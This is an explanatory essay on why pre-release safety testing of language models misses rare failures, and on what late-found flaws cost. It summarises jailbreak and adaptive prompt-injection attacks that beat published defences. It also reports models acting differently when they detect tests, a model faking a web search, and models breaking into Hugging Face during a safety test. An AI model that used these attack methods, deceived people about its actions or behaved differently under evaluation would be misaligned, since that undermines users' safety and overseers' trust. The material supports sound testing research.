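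Many people who find a flaw also have reasons to keep quiet. A developer may fix it without announcing it, and a criminal will want to keep using it. SOCRadar could reconstruct the campaign against European banks only because the attacker had left the server open, with every order still on it. The victim of a poisoned memory may never learn of the attack.

Researchers also look for flaws in products that are easy to inspect. Anyone can download a browser extension and read its code, as The Hacker News did with Claude for Chrome, but outsiders can see much less of a service that runs on a company's own servers. Anthropic's extension appears repeatedly in the 2026 reports, but this is poor evidence that it was less secure than its competitors.

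The number that would best measure testing before release is the share of flaws it misses. If $L$ is the number of flaws that come to light after release and $E$ the number that developers catch earlier, that share is at least

$$\frac{L}{L + E}$$

Published reports give only a lower limit on the number of failures that testing missed, because some flaws remain undiscovered. Developers also rarely publish how many failures they caught before release, so ten known late failures could mean that testing had caught ten others or ten thousand.

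## Why does testing before release miss these failures?

Part of the answer is arithmetic. A developer may test a model on thousands of requests, and users may then send it hundreds of millions. Suppose the model fails on one request in a million, so that $p = 0.000001$. The chance that a test of $n$ requests turns up at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose a model fails on one in a million requests. A test of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of triggering the failure, and the developer would need about three million test requests for a 95% chance of seeing it once. After release, at 100 million requests a day, the same model would fail about 100 times a day.

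The calculation also runs in the other direction. If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the true rate could still be above zero. The highest rate that would give a clean result 5% of the time solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, or

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer can rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 100 million requests a day, the model could still fail up to about 30,000 times a day.

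Even this weak bound holds only if the test requests are a random sample of what users will send and somebody recognises every failure. The second condition is not always met, since several people saw ChatGPT print its training data without realising what it was.

### Attackers choose their inputs

Testing before release can miss these failures because attackers deliberately choose inputs that testers are unlikely to sample. A failure rate is an average over some distribution of inputs, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists the need to state that distribution explicitly as one of the main difficulties in estimating rare failures. Suppose one input in a trillion makes a model give a forbidden answer. A tester who samples at random will almost certainly never find it and can honestly report a tiny failure rate. An attacker who finds that input by searching,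 or reads about it on a forum, can send it every time.

For an image classifier, a limit on pixel changes defines which inputs the defender has to cover. Text has no equivalent limit, so running more random tests still leaves some of these failures undetected.

The developer therefore has to estimate both how often the model will fail in ordinary use and how easily somebody can make it fail. The first is a sampling problem, and researchers have made real progress on it with forecasting methods. Estimates of the second have a much worse record.

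### Forecasting from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how close it came. A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same request can get a thousand refusals and then one harmful answer. The share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour is the request's elicitation probability. If the $i$-th of $n$ requests has elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one bad answer is

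$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, a million requests have a 63% chance of causing at least one, even though no single request looks dangerous.

Much of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high those will go. They turn each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of requests that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that for the highest scores the logarithm of this share falls in roughly a straight line:

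$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The score that one request in $n$ exceeds is then

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

This means that $-\log p$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. Then $-\log_{10} p$ has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. The test probably produced no harmful answers, but a user who sends the worst of the 100,000 requests 60 times can expect one.

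The team tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% did. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a pass-or-fail test on the same requests would often have given no estimate.

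The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers did. Jones and colleagues also never extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real user prompts labelled "toxic" and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. A forecast can be too low when the worst failures come from a rare kind of request that the test set happens to lack, because the line then describes only the other kinds. No forecaster can solve this problem if a model's behaviour on common requests carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the model until its worst failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors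 of 14 to 60.

Another approach is to make rare harmful answers more common during testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes building deliberately unsafe versions of a model, collecting harmful answers from them, and weighting each answer by how likely the original model would be to give it. This method needs far fewer samples to measure how often the original model gives a harmful answer to a particular request, but testers still have to think of the request.

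### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI addresses the problem of unrepresentative tests more directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They then counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations over four releases.

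When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble in the past, cover only forbidden content such as sexual material. In those categories, the tests were right 54% of the time and the simulation 92%. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same worked about as well overall as the simulation, partly because many kinds of misbehaviour were about as common as with the previous model. The simulation's largest error was for cases where the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences between their test software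 and the real product, which they say they have since fixed.

Even a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

Their work also measured how easily a model can tell a test from real use. When asked to classify complete records, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9–100% of those from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. Obvious cues such as exam-style questions gave the tests away. Spotting a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one, but in the tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends), GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62–76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real traffic. That makes a good result on such a test harder to trust. Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem because they are real up to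 the last message.

### Asking thousands of times

Since a model's answers vary, an attacker can also keep asking. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) automated this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their program makes small random changes to the way a harmful request is written, sends each version and stops at the first harmful answer. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's parameters or to know why a version works.

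Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, gave harmful answers to 0.6% of 159 requests when each was asked once in plain words. That rose to 41% with up to 100 attempts per request and 78% with up to 10,000. GPT-4o answered 89% of the requests with 10,000 attempts and half with only 100, which cost $9. These rates are for models from 2024, but they show how badly a test with one attempt per request can understate how often a persistent user will get a harmful answer.

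The success rate rose along a regular curve. If $\text{ASR}$ is the share of requests that succeed within $N$ attempts, then

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a $b$ of about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts roughly halve the left side. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues forecast the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text, though they consistently guessed too low for the models that ended up with the highest rates. Most of the successes were partly luck. When they sent a successful version again, it worked only about 20% of the time.

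Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain where such a curve could come from. If every request had the same chance $\theta$ of succeeding on each attempt, the share still unanswered after $N$ attempts would be $(1-\theta)^N$, which soon falls to almost nothing. Real requests differ. The easy ones succeed early and the hard ones remain, so progress slows down. Feng and colleagues assume that the values of $\theta$ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and derive for large $N$

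$$\text{ASR} \approx 1 - C N^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of requests that the model still withstands. Forecasts of the success rate at 1,000 attempts, based on data from 100, had an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.

They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random-variation attack did worse than a rival method on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer who compares attacks by a single attempt may prepare for the wrong one. Researchers still dispute how far these curves can be extrapolated. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law.

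### The Attacker Moves Second

Every forecast so far keeps the attack method fixed, but real attackers change their method when it stops working. An adaptive attack is one redesigned to beat a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 existing defences with adaptive attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

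Three of the defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting adds special marks to separate trusted text from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage that a program has optimised to prevent harmful answers. Three others (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, which are separate models that look for attacks in the text. The last two defences rely on a secret. Data Sentinel gives a model a hidden test task and checks whether the model still does it when given the untrusted text. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a different, harmless request and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions, since the user's request can't have caused them.

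The team used four kinds of attack: gradient search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model kept rewriting the most promising attempts, and attacks by people. In all four, the attacker repeatedly proposes inputs, scores the results and uses the best to propose better ones. The reinforcement-learning attacker also received each paper's explanation of how its defence worked. For the human attacks, more than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

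Eight of the defences were tested against prompt injection in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. The table covers the seven that can be added to any model, with an undefended model for comparison. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack is the evolutionary search with up to 800 queries per case. Attack percentages are the share of test cases in which the attack worked.

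| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
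| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A developer who relied on it would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini needed no protection, but the adaptive attack succeeded against the undefended model in three quarters of cases. PIGuard, the most resistant defence on Gemini, also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%.

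The remaining defences did no better. Fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while the search succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning beat Circuit Breakers on every request, StruQ in every case and RPO on 98% of requests. It also got past Data Sentinel in every case, and made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with more than 80% accuracy. With Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, the search beat MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker did not know about the defence and in 95% when the attacker had its full design.

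People were the strongest attackers. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both the contestants and the automated search had tried, the search succeeded on 69%, and at least one contestant succeeded on every one. This comparison favours the contestants, because it combines the results of hundreds of people but uses only a single run of the search. Still, the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

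The contest also provides some evidence in the defences' favour when submissions are considered individually. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, a difference that would matter a great deal if attackers had only a few tries. With Spotlighting, however, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it gave no visible protection, at least in that challenge.

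### Why a fixed test set misleads

A fixed set of attacks usually consists of published ones that worked on earlier models, and developers have since had the chance to train against them. A new defence may have simply memorised those particular texts. Partial memorisation is still useful in most of machine learning because future inputs will resemble past ones, but it is less useful in security because attackers look for inputs that differ from past ones.

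Later work has mostly confirmed the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, though its size varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On a Llama model the difference was 11.5 points. These differences are much smaller than in *The Attacker Moves Second*, so the evidence does not support treating a rise from near zero to 90% as a general rule. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks automatically, regained some success against most defences that had stopped the fixed attack, but its attacks did worse than the fixed one against a few weak defences. The result of an adaptive test depends on how good its attacker is, so a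 developer needs to run both fixed and adaptive tests.

A model can also get a low score on such tests by refusing more requests, even if it is no harder to break when it does engage. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) points this out, and it likewise found adaptive attacks far more successful than fixed ones.

### How much an attacker can spend

The most serious objection to *The Attacker Moves Second* is that it gives the attacker unlimited resources. The paper acknowledges this. It tested whether each defence could be beaten, not how much that would cost, and it argues that a defence is not secure in any strong sense if a cluster of rented processors can break it in a day. But most attackers will give up if an attack costs more than it brings in.

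In an example from *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a defamatory article at the first request and another only at the tenth, yet a test that allows ten attempts records a 100% attack success rate for both. The paper proposes reporting how much computation an attack needs before it works on half the requests. For Zou and colleagues' gradient method, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters required about 20 times as much as one with 0.5 billion. For ready-made jailbreak templates, the increase was less than threefold. The larger model therefore looks much safer if the tester uses only the gradient method, but an attacker will choose the templates because they need less computation. All the models studied were open and had at most 8 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

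The attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* did not always need many queries. When the evolutionary search beat a defence, the median number of queries needed to find its first success ranged from 14 to 46 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 38 to 110 on GPT-5 Mini. These medians exclude the cases where the search failed, but a patient amateur could send that many messages in an afternoon. An attacker also needs to find an attack only once if it works on many requests or many victims.

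A stronger criticism is that the search had information many real attackers would lack. It had access to the assistant's reactions and, for the filters, a confidence score. Someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger sees neither, although they could practise on their own account with the same assistant. The study also left out defences that fix the assistant's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the test cases. It therefore does not show that every possible defence fails. The 12 defences it tested all rely on a model to judge or resist hostile text, while the designs it left out avoid this but handle fewer kinds of task.

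### Outside testers have days

Finding adaptive attacks takes time, and outside testers often have little. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days with a new model instead of the weeks they used to get. Several groups often share one connection with a cap on requests, and they reach the cap before they can finish a large evaluation.

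miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures, with an AI model doing most of the research and a person spot-checking it. METR and SecureBio are independent evaluators, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body.

| Model | Released | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
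| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The list is too patchy to show a steady decline, and short testing windows already existed in 2024. But all of these windows are shorter than the 20 working days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research, another evaluator, decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

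A tester who sends one request per second, day and night, for three days sends about 260,000 requests. If every answer is fine, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 86,000 by the rule of three, which is more than 1,000 failures a day for a system that receives 100 million requests a day. This is the easy case, in which the requests are random and the tester spends no time designing attacks.

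Testing is also getting more expensive, as tests of what agents can do use more and more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular cybersecurity test would require unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, thinks testers get short windows and limited access because developers let them in voluntarily and they have to stay on good terms with those developers.

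### The product is more than the model

Even a thorough test may examine something other than what customers will use. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside evaluators of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked with a preview version and had no access to its internals. Google had also switched the safety filters off. That makes sense for testing what the model itself will do, but these tests could not have found a gap in the filters.

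Good test results for one version of a model are weak evidence about the next, because a later version can be better in some respects and worse in others. The red-team study of Anthropic's models found that Claude Fable 5.1 was less than half as vulnerable as its predecessor on child-safety requests under one type of attack, but about ten times as vulnerable to persuasive wording.

Tools multiply the number of systems to test. If a customer can switch 20 connectors on or off independently, there are more than a million combinations, and testing each with 10,000 requests would take over ten billion requests. Developers can concentrate on the common combinations, but suppliers also change their connectors after release, as PromptArmor found.

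Testing an unreleased model on real services would be most realistic, but it could cause the damage that the developer is trying to predict. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during a safety test in July 2026. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the responses of the tools that the tested model used. When the second model had access to past tool results and a copy of the code, another model asked to pick out the real record was wrong 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. This worked for coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, for which the company had full records. A new kind of tool has no past conversations to replay, and Williams and colleagues warn that their forecasts may not hold after a sudden change in what a model can do.

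Sending more requests won't reveal failures that depend on an agent's memory of earlier conversations if each test starts afresh, as most do. Williams and colleagues simulated only the next reply. An agent with memory can read a malicious email on Monday, save a false note from it, and still answer the user's question correctly, then act on the note on Thursday. A tester who checks each conversation separately would pass the agent on Monday, and would see the failure on Thursday only by starting from the altered memory.

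## What does a flaw cost once the model is in use?

The developer bears only part of the harm from a flaw that testing missed. The rest falls on users, on businesses that built products on the model, and sometimes on people who have never used it. Listing these harms separately is useful because a measure that reduces one often increases another.

### Seven costs and who pays them

*On the costs and profit of software defect prediction* (2019) counts lost revenue, contract penalties, patch distribution and repeated testing among the costs of a defect found after ordinary software is released, and a flaw in a deployed language model has additional costs.

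| Cost | What it covers | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, $H$ | Leaked data, stolen money or dangerous help while the flaw is open | Users and outsiders, such as the owners of leaked documents |
| Investigation, $I$ | Reproducing the flaw, finding its cause and working out whom it affected | The developer, affected customers and sometimes outside researchers |
| Fix, $F$ | A new filter, further training or changes to the surrounding software | The developer |
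| Blocked requests, $B$ | Harmless requests that the new safeguard refuses | Users, and the developer if they leave |
| Retesting, $T$ | Checking that products built on the model still work | The businesses that built them |
| Withdrawal, $W$ | Lost service while a model or feature is offline | Customers and the developer |
| Legal exposure, $L$ | Lawyers, fines, damages and contract penalties | The developer, and possibly businesses that resold the model |

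The total is a simple sum:

$$C = H + I + F + B + T + W + L$$

If the developer compensates a victim, the money moves from $H$ to $L$ and should count only once. The sum also overstates the cost of finding the flaw late, because the developer would have had to repair it whenever it was found. The cost of lateness is this total minus what the same flaw would have cost if found during testing. Harm and withdrawal would have been close to zero during testing, but the cost of blocked requests might not have been, since a model trained on new refusals before release can also refuse harmless requests.

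Harm depends on how many attacks succeed per day ($r$), how many days the flaw stays open ($t$) and the average damage per attack ($d$):

$$H = r \times t \times d$$

The average can hide large differences in how much damage each flaw does. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) cites an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime. The damage from flaws in language models may be just as uneven. According to Microsoft, EchoLeak harmed no customers, although it could have leaked a company's confidential documents.

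A flaw can be expensive to investigate even when it is easy to trigger, as it was for the researchers who confirmed that ChatGPT was repeating its training data. When a company withdraws a model, customers lose the whole service, including the parts that worked properly, as happened during the 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

Legal exposure is harder to estimate because it depends on contracts, local law and what the developer knew. In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) ask how responsible a developer is for an attack it knew was possible and did not prevent. They leave the question open.

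A developer deciding how much to spend on testing will count $I$, $F$, $L$ and its own share of $W$. It has less reason to count $H$, $B$ and $T$, which mostly fall on others, so it can calculate its own costs correctly and still test less than would be best for everyone.

### Illustration: blocking an extra 0.5% of harmless requests

Suppose that a model receives 50 million harmless requests a day. To close a flaw, the developer adds a safeguard that wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of them:

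$$50{,}000{,}000 \times 0.005 = 250{,}000$$

That is 250,000 false positives a day. If attackers send 500 requests a day that exploit the flaw, and the safeguard stops every one, it blocks 500 harmless requests for each attack. Considering only these two effects, the safeguard is worth having if an average attack does more than 500 times as much damage as an average false positive.

A flaw that lets strangers empty bank accounts probably passes that test, but one that produces rude poems probably doesn't. If the developer can refine the safeguard until it blocks only 0.05% of harmless requests, the ratio drops to 50.

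All of these numbers are invented, and in practice the damage from a false positive varies widely. A student may lose a few seconds rewording a question, but a security engineer whose daily work resembles an attack could find the model nearly useless.

### Where "100 times more expensive" comes from

Software engineers have long taught that fixing a mistake after delivery costs many times more than fixing it early. If that also held for language models, the cost of the fix alone would be a strong argument for early testing.

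The claim goes back to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who published it in 1976 and developed it in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. The book plots the relative cost of a repair against the stage at which developers make it, using combined data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. The cost rises about a hundredfold for large projects and rises less for small ones.

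NIST's *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002) reproduces figures from Boehm's 1976 article. A repair costs 0.2 units while the team is still deciding the requirements for what the software should do, 1.2 units during coding, 5 during system testing and 15 at installation, which is 75 times the initial cost. The usual explanation is that later work depends on earlier work, so changing one sentence in the requirements can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation.

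Boehm later qualified the rule, writing with Basili in 2001 that repair after delivery is "often" 100 times as expensive as repair during requirements and design, but that the ratio is nearer 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. They added that good design greatly reduces the ratio even in large systems, by confining most repairs to small parts of the program. *An Ounce of Prevention* (McConnell, 2001) gave 50 to 200 times as the highest published ratio for mistakes in requirements, citing a 1988 article by Boehm and Philip Papaccio.

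Some figures in circulation have much weaker support. A popular set of ratios puts the cost of a repair at 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. *Rubric*, an online note on the claim, traces them from a textbook to IBM course notes from 1981. Hillel Wayne (2021), in the newsletter *Computer Things*, reports that Laurent Bossavit searched exhaustively for the study behind a much-copied chart credited to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute" and found none. The institute, if it existed, was an internal training programme.

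Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation for the claim that delay makes issues harder to resolve to Boehm's book or related works. One later paper listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples.

Menzies and colleagues did find other evidence, but it is mixed. Staff from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that the ratios for their large projects were 137 and 117, respectively, but outsiders can't check the data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, some noncritical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

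### NIST's $59.5 billion

In 2002, NIST estimated what the late discovery of software flaws cost the US economy. It hired the Research Triangle Institute (RTI), which received completed surveys from 179 car and aerospace manufacturers that used design software and 98 banks and credit unions that used payment software. RTI also interviewed a small number of software developers.

RTI compared the actual costs with those in a hypothetical scenario where developers find every bug at the stage in which they introduce it. A second, more realistic scenario assumed that developers had better testing tools and users encountered half as many bugs. RTI then scaled up the costs per software tester and per employee to the national economy.

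| Annual cost in the US | Saving if developers found every bug at once | Saving from feasible improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | $21.2 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Software users | $38.3 billion | $11.7 billion |
| Total | $59.5 billion | $22.2 billion |

The $59.5 billion was about 0.6% of US economic output, but it is the cost compared with an unattainable ideal. The $22.2 billion is closer to what could have been saved.

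Users bore almost two thirds of the larger figure. NIST left developers' lost market share out of the total because a sale that one firm loses usually goes to another. Part of the users' cost came from precautions, as companies commonly kept an old system running for a year or more after buying its replacement, in case the new one failed. Businesses that depend on a language model may also pay for precautions, such as keeping a second supplier ready.

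According to the report, the national figures are only approximations. The two industries made up 5% of the economy, and the total excludes government, households and software whose failure could kill people.

A table in the report also shows repairs after release costing up to 30 times as much as early ones, but RTI marked it "Example Only", so it is not a reliable source for a multiplier. The survey answers gave much lower ratios. For design software, developers said a bug took 2.4 hours to fix if found during coding and 13.1 hours if found after release, a ratio of about 5.5. For financial software, the times were 4.9 and 15.3 hours, a ratio of about 3.1. According to NIST's summary, more than half of all bugs were found late, but in the two surveys only 5% and 10% reached customers.

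Even these ratios are based on very few answers. The hours for design software come from four interviews at three companies, which had to estimate because they kept no suitable records. The financial figures also contain an error, because the overall average of 17.4 hours per bug is higher than the 15.3-hour average for the slowest category, which is impossible. RTI based its $21.2 billion estimate of developers' savings on such averages, so the estimate is less certain than its three digits suggest.

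### Looking for the effect in project records

Menzies and colleagues analysed 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 in which developers had recorded their working time in minutes, which is better evidence than estimates. The records also showed the stages in which developers introduced and removed each defect. If the usual claim is right, the time per defect should rise steeply with the gap between the two stages.

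It mostly didn't. The table shows the median time in minutes to resolve a defect. Menzies and colleagues left out combinations with fewer than 30 cases.

| Stage in which the mistake was made | Found in that stage's first review | Found in system testing | Found in acceptance testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 24 | Too few cases |
| Design | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| Coding | 10 | 13 | 16 |

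Most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The one clear exception was planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes to resolve in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing. The slowest cases didn't show a hundredfold increase either. For mistakes in requirements, 90% were resolved within 42 minutes in the first review and within 126 minutes in system testing.

However, the records stop before delivery, so they contain no repairs to software already in use. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported huge increases well before delivery, which should have shown up in their own data too. This is a good argument against Boehm's curve as a general law, but we can infer little from it about flaws that customers discover.

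Every project in the sample also used the Team Software Process, a management method designed to catch mistakes early. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed it. Most of the projects were small, with a median of six people and 61 days. The study measured working time, not the severity of the defects or the damage they did. Menzies and colleagues therefore conclude only that the effect isn't universal. They suggest that it may persist in very large systems, and that modern tools have made old code easier to change.

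*What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (2026) reports that developers took a median of 14 days to close a bug report before release and 25 or 28 days after release, depending on the comparison. These are calendar days, so they include any time the report spent waiting for attention. The median number of people involved rose from two before release to three after.

Twice as long is far less than 100 times, and finding the bugs late may not have caused the difference. Bugs that escape testing are probably difficult ones that would have taken longer to fix at any stage. A fair test would compare similar bugs found at different times. After reading a number of these studies, Wayne still leans towards thinking that late bugs cost more, partly because the slowest repairs tend to involve design problems that people could have caught early.

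For ordinary software, then, fixing a flaw after release probably takes a few times as much work as fixing it early. A ratio near 100 is plausible only for deep mistakes in large systems. None of these studies measured a flaw in a language model, so they provide no ratio for one.

### What carries over to trained models

Boehm's curve rises because later work depends on earlier work, and the same is true of parts of a language model. If harmful knowledge entered the model in pretraining, removing its source would mean repeating pretraining and everything after it. If the model fails to refuse some kind of request, the fix takes less rework, because the developer can add more safety training to the existing model. The forged-click flaw in Claude for Chrome was in ordinary software, and the firm that found it said one extra line of code would be enough to fix it.

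The cost of repairing a flaw in an AI model depends on which layer contains it, and the date of discovery matters most for flaws in the deepest layer. A single cost multiplier for all AI flaws would mean little.

*Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026) argues that teams should check the labels on training examples early. It supports this with the software ratios and a manufacturing rule that preventing a defect costs $1, detecting it $10 and correcting it after failure $100. But it presents the idea that these ratios apply to data labelling as a hypothesis, and calls for experiments that apply the same checks at different stages.

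The harm from a flaw and the disruption from a fix apply to language models more readily than the repair multiplier does. As more people and products come to depend on a language model, as with a payment system, a flaw can do more harm per day and a fix disrupts more work, regardless of how many hours the repair takes.

### Why a model is hard to repair

Programmers can often correct a mistake in ordinary software by changing a few lines. Lohn and Hoffman explain that a model has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from training data rather than a programmer's instructions. They expect fixes for models to be incomplete, slower and more expensive.

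Their main example is the winning entry in a competition to protect image classifiers against adversarial inputs. The defense required extra training on over a billion images, and attacks still worked more than half the time. A customer who installed it as a patch would have had a slightly safer classifier, but its error rate on ordinary images would have risen from 21% to 38%.

The price of retraining can also rule out a fix. OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3, its largest language model at the time, but decided it wasn't serious enough to justify the cost of correcting the data and retraining the model. An outside estimate put that cost at $4.6 million. This figure covers one bug in one model, and OpenAI never paid it, so it can't serve as a typical price for repairing a language model.

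Lohn and Hoffman add that a fix can open another weakness. A defence that makes it harder to hide a tank from a classifier may make it easier to fake one. A developer might reasonably leave a known flaw alone for any of these reasons. Users then have to manage the risk, for example by adding a second sensor or keeping sensitive data away from the model. In the sum, the developer saves on $F$ while $H$ continues.

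Some of the brief has become outdated since March 2022. Lohn and Hoffman thought that attacks on models were too unreliable to be much use in practice, and recommended that researchers share working attacks more readily than they do for ordinary software. They were thinking of attacks like a pattern painted on a missile launcher, which fails if a single video frame reveals the launcher. Their reasoning doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because an attacker needs only one good answer and can copy the text that produced it.

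### Fast filters

Lohn and Hoffman also wrote before developers routinely placed safety classifiers around their language models. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can add such a filter without changing any parameters, and the filter protects every user at once. Companies can also distribute ordinary programs quickly. Menzies and colleagues mention that, years before their study, Facebook was sending a 1.5-gigabyte program to its servers every day in 30 minutes.

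A developer who already knows what to block could therefore ship a filter within hours. In the formula for harm, $t$ would fall from months to less than a day, and a flaw found late might do very little harm. This is the best argument against the claim that every late fix is ruinous.

Speed affects the other terms, though. A developer in a hurry has little time to measure false positives, and the easiest filter to write is often one that blocks too much. A rushed filter may also be too narrow, as Microsoft's first fix for Bing Chat was. If attackers get around a filter in a week, the developer incurs $I$ and $F$ again.

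### Updates that break customers' products

When the developer retrains the model instead, answers unrelated to the flaw can change too, because the same parameters produce all of them. The effects can be hard to predict, as with Claude Fable 5.1, which resisted some attacks better than its predecessor and others worse.

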